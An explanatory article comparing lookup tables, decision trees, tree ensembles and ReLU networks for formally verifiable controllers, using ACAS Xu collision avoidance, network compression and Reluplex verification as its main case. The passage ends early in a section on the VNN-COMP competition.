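# Choosing lookup tables, decision trees or other verifiable models over neural networks in safety-critical systems

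## What makes a model verifiable

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cost lives or property, such as an aircraft, a car or a medical device. It must undergo extensive validation and testing before it is certified or deployed (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). Many of these systems depend on a component that uses a few measurements to choose an action, such as a controller that decides when a car should brake. Engineers can build that component as a neural network, a function whose numerical weights come from training on examples, or as a simpler model, such as a lookup table or a decision tree. With the simpler model, they can often prove how the component will behave on every possible input. The same proof for a neural network may take days of computing or never finish in a useful time, but the network is often smaller or more accurate.

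### Specifications, tests and proofs

Verifying a model means proving that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the model must or must not do. Corso and colleagues count any violation of the specification as a failure. "Brake whenever the distance to the car ahead is under 10 m" is a specification, but "drive safely" is too vague to prove.

Some tasks are hard to specify. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that writing down exactly when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network. Researchers therefore verify other properties of image classifiers, for instance that a small change to the picture does not change its label. Controllers with a few physically meaningful inputs are much easier to specify, and they are also the ones for which a table or a tree is a realistic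 alternative.

A test runs the model on one input and checks the result. A simulation runs it over many steps in a model of the world. Both can miss rare failures. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the example that if a near mid-air collision has a probability of one in a billion, engineers would have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate that probability reliably. They can greatly reduce the computing needed by steering the simulation towards dangerous encounters, but they still have no guarantee about the encounters they didn't simulate.

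Exact verification is a procedure that, given enough time, either proves a property for every allowed input or returns an input that breaks it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that, in practice, verification tools search for a counterexample, meaning an allowed input whose output violates the property. If a tool proves that no counterexample exists, the property holds for every allowed input.

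Other methods are faster but approximate. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes how they compute a region that contains every output the network can produce. If the whole region satisfies the specification, so does the network. If part of the region violates it, the violation may be a false alarm, because the region can include outputs that no input produces.

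Verifiable models still need testing. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls testing and simulation crucial even though they cannot give formal guarantees. One team flew 279 scripted encounters to test a new collision-avoidance system and collected pilots' opinions of the alerts, which a proof about the model's outputs could not have provided.

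### One braking rule in four forms

An example controller has two inputs, the distance *d* to the car ahead (0 to 40 m) and the closing speed *v* (0 to 20 m/s), and two possible outputs, "brake" and "carry on". The specification requires "brake" for every distance under 10 m, whatever the closing speed. The four toy models below compute slightly different functions, but all must meet this specification.

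**Lookup table.** A lookup table is a stored list of outputs, one for each point of a grid laid over the inputs. This one has fifteen entries:

| Closing speed | 0 m | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m/s | brake | brake | carry on | carry on | carry on |
| 10 m/s | brake | brake | brake | carry on | carry on |
| 20 m/s | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake |

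Real measurements fall between the grid points, so the controller first maps each input to the nearest grid value, a step engineers call input rounding or quantization. Proving the property means checking every entry that a distance under 10 m can lead to. These distances round to 0 m or 10 m, which leaves six entries. All six are "brake", so the property holds. A mistake would be easy to miss in the 10 m column. A designer who reasoned that the rule covers only distances under 10 m might have stored "carry on" at 10 m and 0 m/s, and then the controller would not brake for a slowly approaching car 9 m away.

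Larger tables often store a score for each action in each situation, called a Q-value, which estimates the action's long-run value. The controller takes a weighted average of each action's scores at the surrounding grid points and chooses the action with the best result. Reviewers can still check the controller's choices by reading the entries. If "brake" scores higher than "carry on" at all four corners of a cell, it also scores higher everywhere inside the cell, because the averages for both actions use the same weights.

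**Decision tree.** A decision tree is a chain of threshold tests on single inputs that ends in a leaf holding the output. This one tests the closing speed first and has five leaves:

- speed under 5 m/s, distance under 10 m: brake
- speed under 5 m/s, distance 10 m or more: carry on
- speed 5 m/s or more, distance under 20 m: brake
- speed from 5 to under 10 m/s, distance 20 m or more: carry on
- speed 10 m/s or more, distance 20 m or more: brake

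Each leaf covers a rectangle of inputs. Only two of the rectangles contain distances under 10 m, and both leaves are "brake", so the property holds. The work of checking grows in proportion to the number of leaves. The drawback is that every cut runs parallel to an axis, which makes the boundaries coarse. At 19 m and 5 m/s, for example, the controller brakes even though it would take almost four seconds to cover the distance.

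**Tree ensemble.** A tree ensemble consists of many decision trees whose outputs a program adds up, as in boosted trees, or puts to a vote, as in random forests. Here three very small trees each contribute a number, and the controller brakes if the sum is above zero:

| Tree | Test | If true | If false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | distance under 10 m | +2 | −2 |
| B | speed under 10 m/s | −2 | +4 |
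| C | speed under 10 m/s | +1 | −1 |

No single tree is enough to prove the property, so the proof has to combine them. Under 10 m, tree A contributes +2. At speeds under 10 m/s, trees B and C add −2 and +1, for a total of 1. At higher speeds, B and C add +4 and −1, for a total of 5. Both totals are positive, so the property holds.

Adding the lowest value from each tree gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which would be a violation, but no input produces that total because the −2 needs a speed under 10 m/s and tree C's −1 needs a speed of at least 10 m/s. Approximate methods can raise false alarms like this. Ruling them out requires checking combinations of leaves, and *k* trees with *m* leaves each have up to *m*ᵏ combinations, though many are impossible.

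**ReLU network.** A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this layer by layer. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit") the function is max(0, *z*), so a unit outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. That makes the whole network piecewise linear: the inputs divide into regions, and within each region the output follows an ordinary linear formula. Two units are enough for the braking rule:

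*h*₁ = max(0, 2*v* − 10)

*h*₂ = max(0, *d*)

*s* = 10 + *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the controller brakes if *s* > 0

Bollig uses the same method to build a network that computes the larger of two numbers. Here 10 + *h*₁ equals the larger of 10 and 2*v*, so the controller brakes when the gap is less than 10 m or less than the distance travelled in two seconds.

The network has no cells or leaves to read, and testing it at a grid of points would prove nothing about the points in between. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make this objection to an earlier method in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced an influential exact verifier. An exact verifier can instead construct a proof by splitting each unit into an active case, where the unit outputs its sum, and an inactive case, where it outputs zero. Two units give four combinations, but the distance is never negative, so *h*₂ always equals *d* and only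 the two cases of *h*₁ remain. If *h*₁ is inactive, *v* is at most 5 and *s* = 10 − *d*, which is positive for every distance under 10 m. If *h*₁ is active, *v* is above 5 and *s* = 2*v* − *d*, which is also positive for those distances because 2*v* exceeds 10.

Training rarely produces such round numbers. Suppose it had produced 9.8 instead of 10 in the last formula. In the inactive case, *s* is then 9.8 − *d*, and the verifier returns a counterexample such as *d* = 9.9 and *v* = 0. The model violates the specification on about half a per cent of the inputs it covers, so a hundred tests drawn uniformly at random from those inputs would miss every violation about 60 per cent of the time.

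### Why networks are hard to check

With *n* units, the number of cases can reach 2ⁿ. Everything within a case is linear, so linear programming, a fast standard technique, can settle it. Bollig shows that for a network with no ReLUs, the whole question can be settled in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of cases, which for a network of 300 units can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

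The Reluplex paper proves that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare such a problem to a Sudoku, which is slow to fill in but quick to check. A proposed counterexample is also quick to check, by running it through the network once. If no counterexample exists, there may be no comparably short proof of that.

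Verifying a ReLU network is hard because ReLUs can act as logic gates. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise, which is a logical "or". With enough of these gates, a network can encode any puzzle from a family known to be NP-complete. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all those puzzles quickly.

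Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which nobody had publicly settled by late November 2026. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that month resolving a related algebraic question. Even if a method does exist, it might be too slow to use.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and in the Reluplex experiments, the search could often ignore many of the network's units. By contrast, the work of checking a table or a single tree grows only in proportion to the number of entries or leaves. However, the number of entries in a table multiplies with every input added.

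### Verifiable, verified and transparent

A model is verifiable when exact verification takes a manageable amount of work, even if the model fails. The table with the wrong entry at 10 m is verifiable because reading six entries is enough to show that it fails.

A model is verified when someone has proved that it meets a stated specification. The proof covers only that specification, so a controller that braked constantly would satisfy the 10 m property but be useless on the road. The proof also assumes that the inputs are accurate, so a verified controller may not brake if a sensor reports 12 m when the true gap is 9 m.

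A model is transparent, or interpretable, when a person can follow its decisions from the model itself. Bollig compares two small networks, each with three ReLU units in the same layout. One has weights of 1, −1 and 0 and computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is hard to tell what it computes. Because each network has only three ReLU units, a verifier has at most eight cases to check for either one. A computer can also check a table with millions of entries, which is too large for a person to follow.

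People confuse interpretability with verifiability partly because the two often occur together. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes symbolic methods as often more transparent and easier to verify than learned ones, which typically scale better. One of its case studies is a hospital triage assistant that applies rules specified by clinicians, so staff can examine its reasoning. The argument for preferring models that people can examine in this way is separate from the argument for exact proof.

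### From one output to a whole journey

The 10 m rule is an open-loop property, meaning it concerns one output of the model. A closed-loop property, such as "the car never hits the one ahead", concerns what happens when the model controls a physical system over time. Proving the 10 m rule does not prove that the car will never hit the one ahead. Suppose the brakes act at once and slow the car by 8 m/s². Stopping from a closing speed of 20 m/s then takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m, so a controller that brakes only under 10 m meets the specification but still hits the car ahead at more than 15 m/s.

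The toy network with the round numbers does better, since from 20 m/s it starts braking when the gap is just under 40 m. When the gap is down to 24 m, the closing speed is 12 m/s, so the gap equals two seconds of travel and the controller releases the brakes. A moment later it applies them again, and the brakes chatter until the gap reaches 10 m. This chatter appears only over time, not in any single output. A closed-loop proof therefore needs a model of the car as well as of the controller, and it holds only as far as the car model is right.

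### The recurring case: ACAS Xu

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that recommend a manoeuvre in the last minute before a possible mid-air collision. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its core is a large table of scores, which the designers computed by working backwards from the moment of collision. For turns, the table covers seven quantities, including the range and bearing of the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. Because the table needs so much memory, researchers trained neural networks to replace it, and an early prototype used 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each.

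The Reluplex paper proved open-loop properties of these networks, such as that they never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. It did not establish whether following their advice avoids collisions. Regulators have accepted the table in ACAS Xa, the version designed to replace the current system on airliners. Katz and colleagues write in their review of collision avoidance that certifying neural networks will require new regulatory processes.

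The same function thus exists in a form that regulators know how to approve and in a smaller form that is much harder to check. The choice between them depends on what the network improves, how much work it takes to prove it safe, and who bears the added risk. Savings in memory or hardware go mostly to the manufacturer and the operator, but people in other aircraft and on the ground are in danger if the network gives a wrong output for an input that nobody managed to check.

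## Lookup tables and the neural networks that compress them

The designers of ACAS X specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer calculates a table of the best advice for every situation on a grid. Manufacturers receive the finished table, and an update means loading a new one. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the older system that ACAS Xa should replace on airliners, runs on if-then rules. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule could shift the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that were hard to predict.

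### Computing the scores

The calculation starts from a Markov decision process, a model of a system that moves from one state to another step by step, partly by chance and partly in response to actions. In the tables for vertical advice, a state consists of the altitude difference between the two aircraft, their two climb rates, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. That time replaces a full description of the horizontal geometry, which keeps the number of states manageable. The table for turns describes the horizontal geometry in full and reduces the vertical geometry to a single time.

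The actions are the advisories the system can issue. The turn table in ACAS Xu has five: "clear of conflict", and a left or right turn at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The model gives a probability for each next state, assuming that the intruder (the other aircraft) accelerates at random and the pilot takes a variable time to respond. It also assigns a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small penalty, because pilots may stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often.

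A technique known as dynamic programming then fills in the table, working backwards from the moment of closest approach. The score of action *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *R* is the immediate penalty (written as a negative number), *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, and the last term is the score of the best action available in *s*′. The sum runs over all possible next states.

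Suppose a collision scores −100 and an advisory scores −1. One step before closest approach, the chance of a collision is 30 per cent with no advisory, 5 per cent with "climb" and 20 per cent with "descend". The expected scores are −30, −1 − 5 = −6, and −1 − 20 = −21, so "climb" is best and the state's value is −6. Suppose an earlier state leads to this one 10 per cent of the time if the system gives no advisory, and otherwise leads to safety. Giving no advisory in the earlier state scores 0.1 × −6 = −0.6. An immediate "climb" scores at best −1, even if it removes all danger, so the best choice is to wait.

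The same arithmetic explains why an optimal table can give no alert just before a collision. Katz and colleagues show a region in which neither climbing nor descending would prevent the collision. There, "no advisory" scores best because an alert would only add to the penalty.

The scores are optimal for a model and penalties that people choose. The ACAS X team spent 15 months alternating between running simulations and adjusting the logic before the balance between safety and alerts was acceptable.

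### Looking up an advisory in flight

Sensors give only an approximate position for the intruder, so the system weights a small set of possible states by likelihood and chooses the action with the highest weighted average score. It then adjusts the scores for factors outside the model, for example by penalising "descend" close to the ground. If several intruders are nearby, it finds each action's worst score over all of them and picks the action whose worst score is highest. These steps need every action's score, so storing only the best action for each state would not be enough.

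States rarely fall exactly on grid points. Katz and colleagues describe multilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the values at the surrounding grid points. Lookups in the ACAS Xu turn table that researchers later compressed used the nearest grid point instead.

Averaging makes the advice smoother but complicates checking. When the best action differs between the corners of a cell, an action that is best at none of them can still score highest in the middle. Suppose that at two neighbouring grid points "climb" scores 10 and 0, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each average 5, so "level off" scores highest with 6. A reviewer who read only the best action at each grid point would miss that "level off" can be advised between them.

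### The size of the table

Dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes of numbers for the ACAS Xu turn table, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). The designers remove grid points where neighbouring scores vary smoothly, which shrinks the table by a factor of 180. This leaves 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million scores, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes per score. Pagetti (2023) puts the ACAS Xu tables at 4 GB in a presentation on replacing them with networks.

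Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted something that would run on equipment already in service. No formal limit exists for such equipment, but Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 MB would fit. An earlier project had found that scores for ACAS Xa could be stored in two bytes instead of four with no appreciable loss, but halving the turn table would still leave it ten times too large. The reason to use a network was therefore the cost of certifying memory, not the quality of the table's advice.

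### Checking a table against proven safe regions

One pass through the relevant entries is enough to check an open-loop property of a table. Whether the table's advice prevents collisions is a closed-loop question, and answering it by simulating every possible future from every grid point would be infeasible.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), working with the ACAS X developers, got around this problem in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. For each vertical advisory, they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory cannot lead to a near mid-air collision. They proved this once for all parameter values, then compared the table's advisory with the safe regions at every grid point.

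An aircraft has vertical speed *v* when its pilot is advised to climb at *w* or faster. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at *a* or more, where *a* is usually a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches *w*. After *t* seconds of the weakest permitted response, the aircraft has gained a height of *vt* + *at*²/2 if it is still accelerating, or *wt* − (*w* − *v*)²/(2*a*) if it has reached *w*. Every other permitted response keeps the aircraft at or above this path. An intruder is therefore safe if it always stays below, or to the side of, the collision zone around an aircraft flying this path.

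The condition "at every moment *t*" is convenient for a proof but slow to test billions of times. The team therefore wrote a second version without it, a set of plain inequalities, and proved the two equivalent in KeYmaera, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof. Transferring the safety proof from one version to the other originally took more than 200 proof commands. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) reduced that to 16 with a method for reusing a proof after part of a model changes, which is useful when designers revise a system repeatedly.

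The comparison covered run 13, a development version of ACAS Xa. Its logic consists of two tables that the system consults in succession, one with 698,819 points and one with 38,053,125. Together they give 648,591,384,375 combinations to check, because any horizontal situation can occur with any vertical one. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer account, reports that the checks took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines with 48 cores each.

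The 2015 comparison, which assumed that pilots react after three seconds, found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of all combinations. In each of these, the table's advisory fell outside its safe region although another advisory would have been safe. The remaining 97.7 per cent includes both safe advice and situations in which no advisory met the conditions, so it is not a safety rate. In the 2016 account, Jeannin and colleagues limited this check to the roughly 196 billion combinations in which no advisory was yet in force. They again found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8 per cent of those combinations.

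In one counterexample, two aircraft are flying head-on, 4,000 ft apart and closing at 180 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher and descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at the same rate. If both continue, they cross in altitude well before they meet and are about 1,000 ft apart vertically when they pass 22 seconds later. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 ft, while the intruder descends about 1,110 ft by the time they meet. They then pass with only 67 ft of vertical separation, a near mid-air collision that would not have happened if the pilot had ignored the advisory.

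Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving those estimates. The developers had independently found a very similar case through simulation, but formal checking showed how many grid points had faults of this general kind.

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples are less alarming because the safe regions assume that the pilot follows the first advisory for ever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one every second and often waits by design, as in the arithmetic above. When the team allowed for a later correction, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, or at most 0.14 per cent of the combinations, depending on how quickly pilots react and how hard aircraft can accelerate. In one of these cases, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 ft above and descending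 faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest later "descend" advisory would be too weak to avoid the intruder, but an initial "climb" would have worked.

The comparison assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line and that both aircraft's positions are known perfectly, and it leaves out the adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. The conditions are also stricter than necessary in places, so some counterexamples may be harmless. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) later proved safe regions for an intruder that manoeuvres, even unhelpfully, as long as its acceleration stays within a known limit.

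A more basic gap is that the team checked only the table's grid points, while the system interpolates between them to choose its advice. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their work a thorough test of the tables, not a verification. Even for a lookup table, a proof that covers every input requires more than reading the entries. Still, the team could check every grid point, and doing so revealed dangerous advice in a system that experts had optimised and simulated for years.

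### Compressing the table without a network

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) tests two ways of shrinking the turn table. The conventional one, which the paper calls origami compression, splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and current advisory. It subtracts a set of baseline scores from each, which makes many of the tables look alike, and then stores one copy for each group of similar tables. It also uses mirror symmetry, since a left turn away from an intruder on the right resembles a right turn away from one on the left.

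A tolerance setting determines how similar two tables must be before they share a copy. With the strictest setting tested, the compressed version took up 813 MB and the best action changed in 0.34 per cent of states. With the loosest, all 25 tables shared one copy and the size fell to 173 MB, but the best action changed in 11.6 per cent of states. Lookups took about 30 per cent longer than with the original table. No version was under 120 MB.

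The 2018 study also tried decision trees, which stayed under 100 MB but changed the best action in more than 6 per cent of states. Linear regression, which fits a single straight-line formula to the scores, did about as well as always guessing the average, because its typical error of 17.9 was about as large as the spread of the scores.

### Training a network on the table

For the second approach, the researchers trained a ReLU network on the table's 120 million states to reproduce their scores. The network takes the seven quantities that describe a state and outputs five scores. It has six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, which occupy 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Training took four days on four graphics processors.

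Developers usually train such a network to minimise the squared error of its scores. This makes the scores accurate on average but can change the advice, because the best two actions often have nearly equal scores. If the table has −1.0 for "weak left" and −1.1 for "clear of conflict", a network that outputs −1.08 and −1.02 is off by only 0.08 on each score but reverses the choice. Training the network only to pick the right action would avoid this, but the system would then lack the scores it needs to average over uncertain positions.

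Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalises underestimating the best action's score, or overestimating any other action's score, more than an equal error in the opposite direction. The extra penalty is four times as large for the best action, because each state has one best action and four others. As a result, small errors tend to widen the gap between the best action and the rest instead of closing it. In states where the table called for a turn, the network chose the same action as the table 72 to 74 per cent of the time with the ordinary loss and 90 to 94 per cent with the asymmetric loss.

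Over all states, including the many where the right answer is "clear of conflict", the network's best action differed from the table's about 2 per cent of the time, or in some 2.4 million of the grid's 120 million states. The network ranked the top two actions differently from the table more often, in 24 per cent of states, compared with 7 per cent for the strictest origami version.

### Collision and alert rates

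The researchers tested each version in a simulator, running about 1.5 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise and weighting each by how likely it is in real airspace.

| Version | Memory | Best action changed | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original table | 2,400 MB | – | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
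| Origami, strictest | 813 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, looser | 447 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% | 0.68% |
| Origami, loosest | 173 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% | 1.18% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% |

The network had 18 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it imitated. The 447 MB origami version came close to that reduction, but only by alerting much more often. The network alerted slightly less often than the table. Alert rates above 50 per cent look high because most of the simulated encounters were near misses. Julian and colleagues caution that the reduction in alerts might not hold for a broader sample of flights.

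### Forty-five small networks

The network's weakness was speed. A calculation took 0.32 milliseconds in the first study, about 100 times as long as a table lookup, though an optimised software library cut this to 0.077 milliseconds. In the 2018 study, the whole system ran 50 times slower with the network. Aircraft computers are slower than the test machines, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders, each with several possible positions, within one second.

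Julian and colleagues first tried pruning, deleting the connections with the smallest weights and retraining. Removing 60 per cent of the connections doubled the errors and still saved far too little time. They then divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each. Every network had six layers of 45 units, slightly smaller than the 300-unit networks in the Reluplex experiments. The total memory stayed about the same, but the system ran only one small network for each state, and the whole system was 3 per cent faster than with the table.

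The researchers tested this version on 10 million encounters. By then the developers had also changed the table to prevent "split" advisories, in which it marks an encounter as over and then alerts again, so the rates below are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alert | Reversal | Split advisory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.7% |
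| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.0% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.5% |
| After also training for in-flight adjustments | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.0% |

The first neural network increased near mid-air collisions by 25 per cent, even though plots of its advice looked much like the table's. One cause was a penalty in the table that discourages ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other. The penalty makes the score for "clear of conflict" drop abruptly from about zero to −15 or lower. A ReLU network is a continuous function, so it has difficulty reproducing such a jump. Because the network's parameters affect its output everywhere, trying to fit the jump also made the scores worse elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the system add it back afterwards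 with an exact formula.

The remaining problem came from the asymmetric loss. ACAS X adjusts the scores in flight, for instance to stop a strong turn advisory from ending too early. The loss had raised the best action's score and lowered the others, so these adjustments were often too small to change which action was chosen. Designers could therefore no longer tune the network as they had tuned the table. The researchers fixed this by applying the adjustments first and treating the resulting best action as the correct one during training.

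The final version had 1.4 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, but 16 per cent more reversals. If all 10 million encounters counted equally, the difference in near mid-air collisions would be about 21 out of nearly 1,500, which could easily be chance. The 18 per cent improvement in the first study came from a network that was too slow to use. The version that could run in real time needs a thousandth of the table's memory, and the evidence supports treating its collision risk as about equal to the table's.

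### How a copy can outperform the original

A network can do better than the table it learned from, which Julian and colleagues attribute to interpolation. With nearest-neighbour lookup, the advice changes in steps, and an aircraft may have to cross half a grid cell before the next entry applies. The network takes the exact measurements and fits a smooth function to the table's scores. Its alert regions have smooth edges, which sometimes extend a little further than the table's.

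In one simulated encounter, the table and the network both advised a left turn, but the network did so slightly earlier. The aircraft following the network passed in front of the intruder. The one following the table could not get clear, reversed its turn to try to pass behind, and had a near mid-air collision. In another encounter from the later study, the network alerted seven seconds before the table.

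This explanation also limits what the result can prove about networks. The table in these simulations was a thinned-out copy of a much larger one, and the lookup used the crudest form of interpolation. Averaging over neighbouring grid points, as Katz and colleagues describe for ACAS X, would also smooth the table's advice and might recover some of the same benefit without a network. The averages also don't measure the worst case. A network with an 18 per cent improvement could still give dangerous advice in some of the states where it disagrees with the table. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot rule this out and point to Reluplex as a possible remedy. Others have proposed a Safety Net, which keeps the network and stores a table of its errors beside it.

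### What the standards and fielded systems use

The published standards for ACAS X, which RTCA in the United States and its European counterpart EUROCAE develop jointly, specify tables. DO-385A covers ACAS Xa and gives manufacturers the logic as program code to use with the table. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves the equipment under a corresponding order, TSO-C219. DO-386 covers ACAS Xu. Before the airliner standard was implemented in equipment, crews flew ACAS Xa in ordinary operations across the United States for nine months, which led to further changes in the alert logic and in the software that tracks other aircraft. As of October 2025, TCAS was still the system regulators required on large aircraft, and Katz and colleagues expected it to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives. Katz and colleagues mention neural compression of the tables only as research.

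Much of that research uses HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) compares them with the standards and finds that they cover only part of the required range. HCAS, for example, handles intruders up to 56,000 ft away, while DO-386 calls for surveillance out to about 85,000 ft in head-on encounters. A proof about an HCAS network therefore doesn't apply to a network for the full system.

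Exact compression is now an alternative to the neural network. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) store the certified ACAS Xu tables as a graph of yes-or-no tests on the input that stores identical branches only once. Unlike the looser origami versions, the graph gives exactly the same answers as the table. Boniol and colleagues report that it uses much less memory and gives fast, predictable lookups on the small computers that aircraft carry. Anything engineers have already established about the table's entries also holds for the compressed version, whereas they would have to prove each property again for a network.

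## What it costs to verify the compressed network

Simulation could not rule out dangerous advice from the 45 compressed ACAS Xu networks in some of the states where they disagree with the table. An exact verifier can rule out one specific mistake at a time. Each check often took hours for a single network in 2017, and by 2026 it took seconds. Proving that the advice prevents collisions takes much more work, because the proof has to account for the aircraft's motion over time.

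### How an exact verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a range for each input and a description of the outputs that would count as a violation. It doesn't have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, because many units can't change state within the given input ranges. The verifier starts by calculating bounds on each unit's sum. If the bounds show that the sum is always positive or always negative, the unit's state is fixed, and the verifier only has to split the remaining units into cases.

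Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, and two units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The verifier has to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their upper bounds gives only *y* ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove this. The verifier then splits *h*₁ into two cases. If *h*₁ is active, *x* is at least 0, so *h*₂ outputs zero and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *h*₁ is inactive, *x* is at most 0 and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. The state of *h*₁ determines the state of *h*₂, so the verifier needs two cases instead of four.

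Tighter bounds can make even that split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, *h*₁ never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, nor *h*₂ above (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these two lines, *x* cancels out and leaves *y* ≤ 1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best-performing tools use a graphics processor to carry such linear bounds through the network, and split cases where the bounds are inconclusive. For small networks, some tools split the input range instead of the units.

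Reluplex, the 2017 verifier, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It treats a unit's sum and its output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split about 10 per cent of the units, tighter bounds often settled all the rest. Checking one property took about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases.

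Verification can also take longer when the input range is wider. Katz and colleagues took several inputs to one ACAS Xu network and checked whether the advisory stayed the same when every input value could shift by up to δ. For one input, the proof took six seconds with δ = 0.01 but four hours with δ = 0.1.

### Ten properties in 2017

General-purpose solvers could answer few queries about these networks. Katz and colleagues tested five such solvers and Reluplex on eight simple queries, allowing up to four hours per query. Two of the five answered none, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

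They then wrote ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should satisfy. Properties 3 and 4, for example, forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Property 5 requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Properties 1 to 4 apply to many of the 45 networks, and the other six apply to one network each.

Reluplex ran 171 queries, each checking one property on one network. It proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The 166 queries it resolved took about 244 hours of computing. The longest proof, for property 6, took 50 hours.

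Nearly all the counterexamples concerned property 2, which says that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest (worst) score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues later judged these failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The property was at fault because it had not allowed for this preference.

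The counterexample to property 8 was a real error. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should either continue that advice or report "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

### The same networks in 2025 and 2026

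VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, still uses these networks and properties. It applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186 queries, and allows about two minutes per query.

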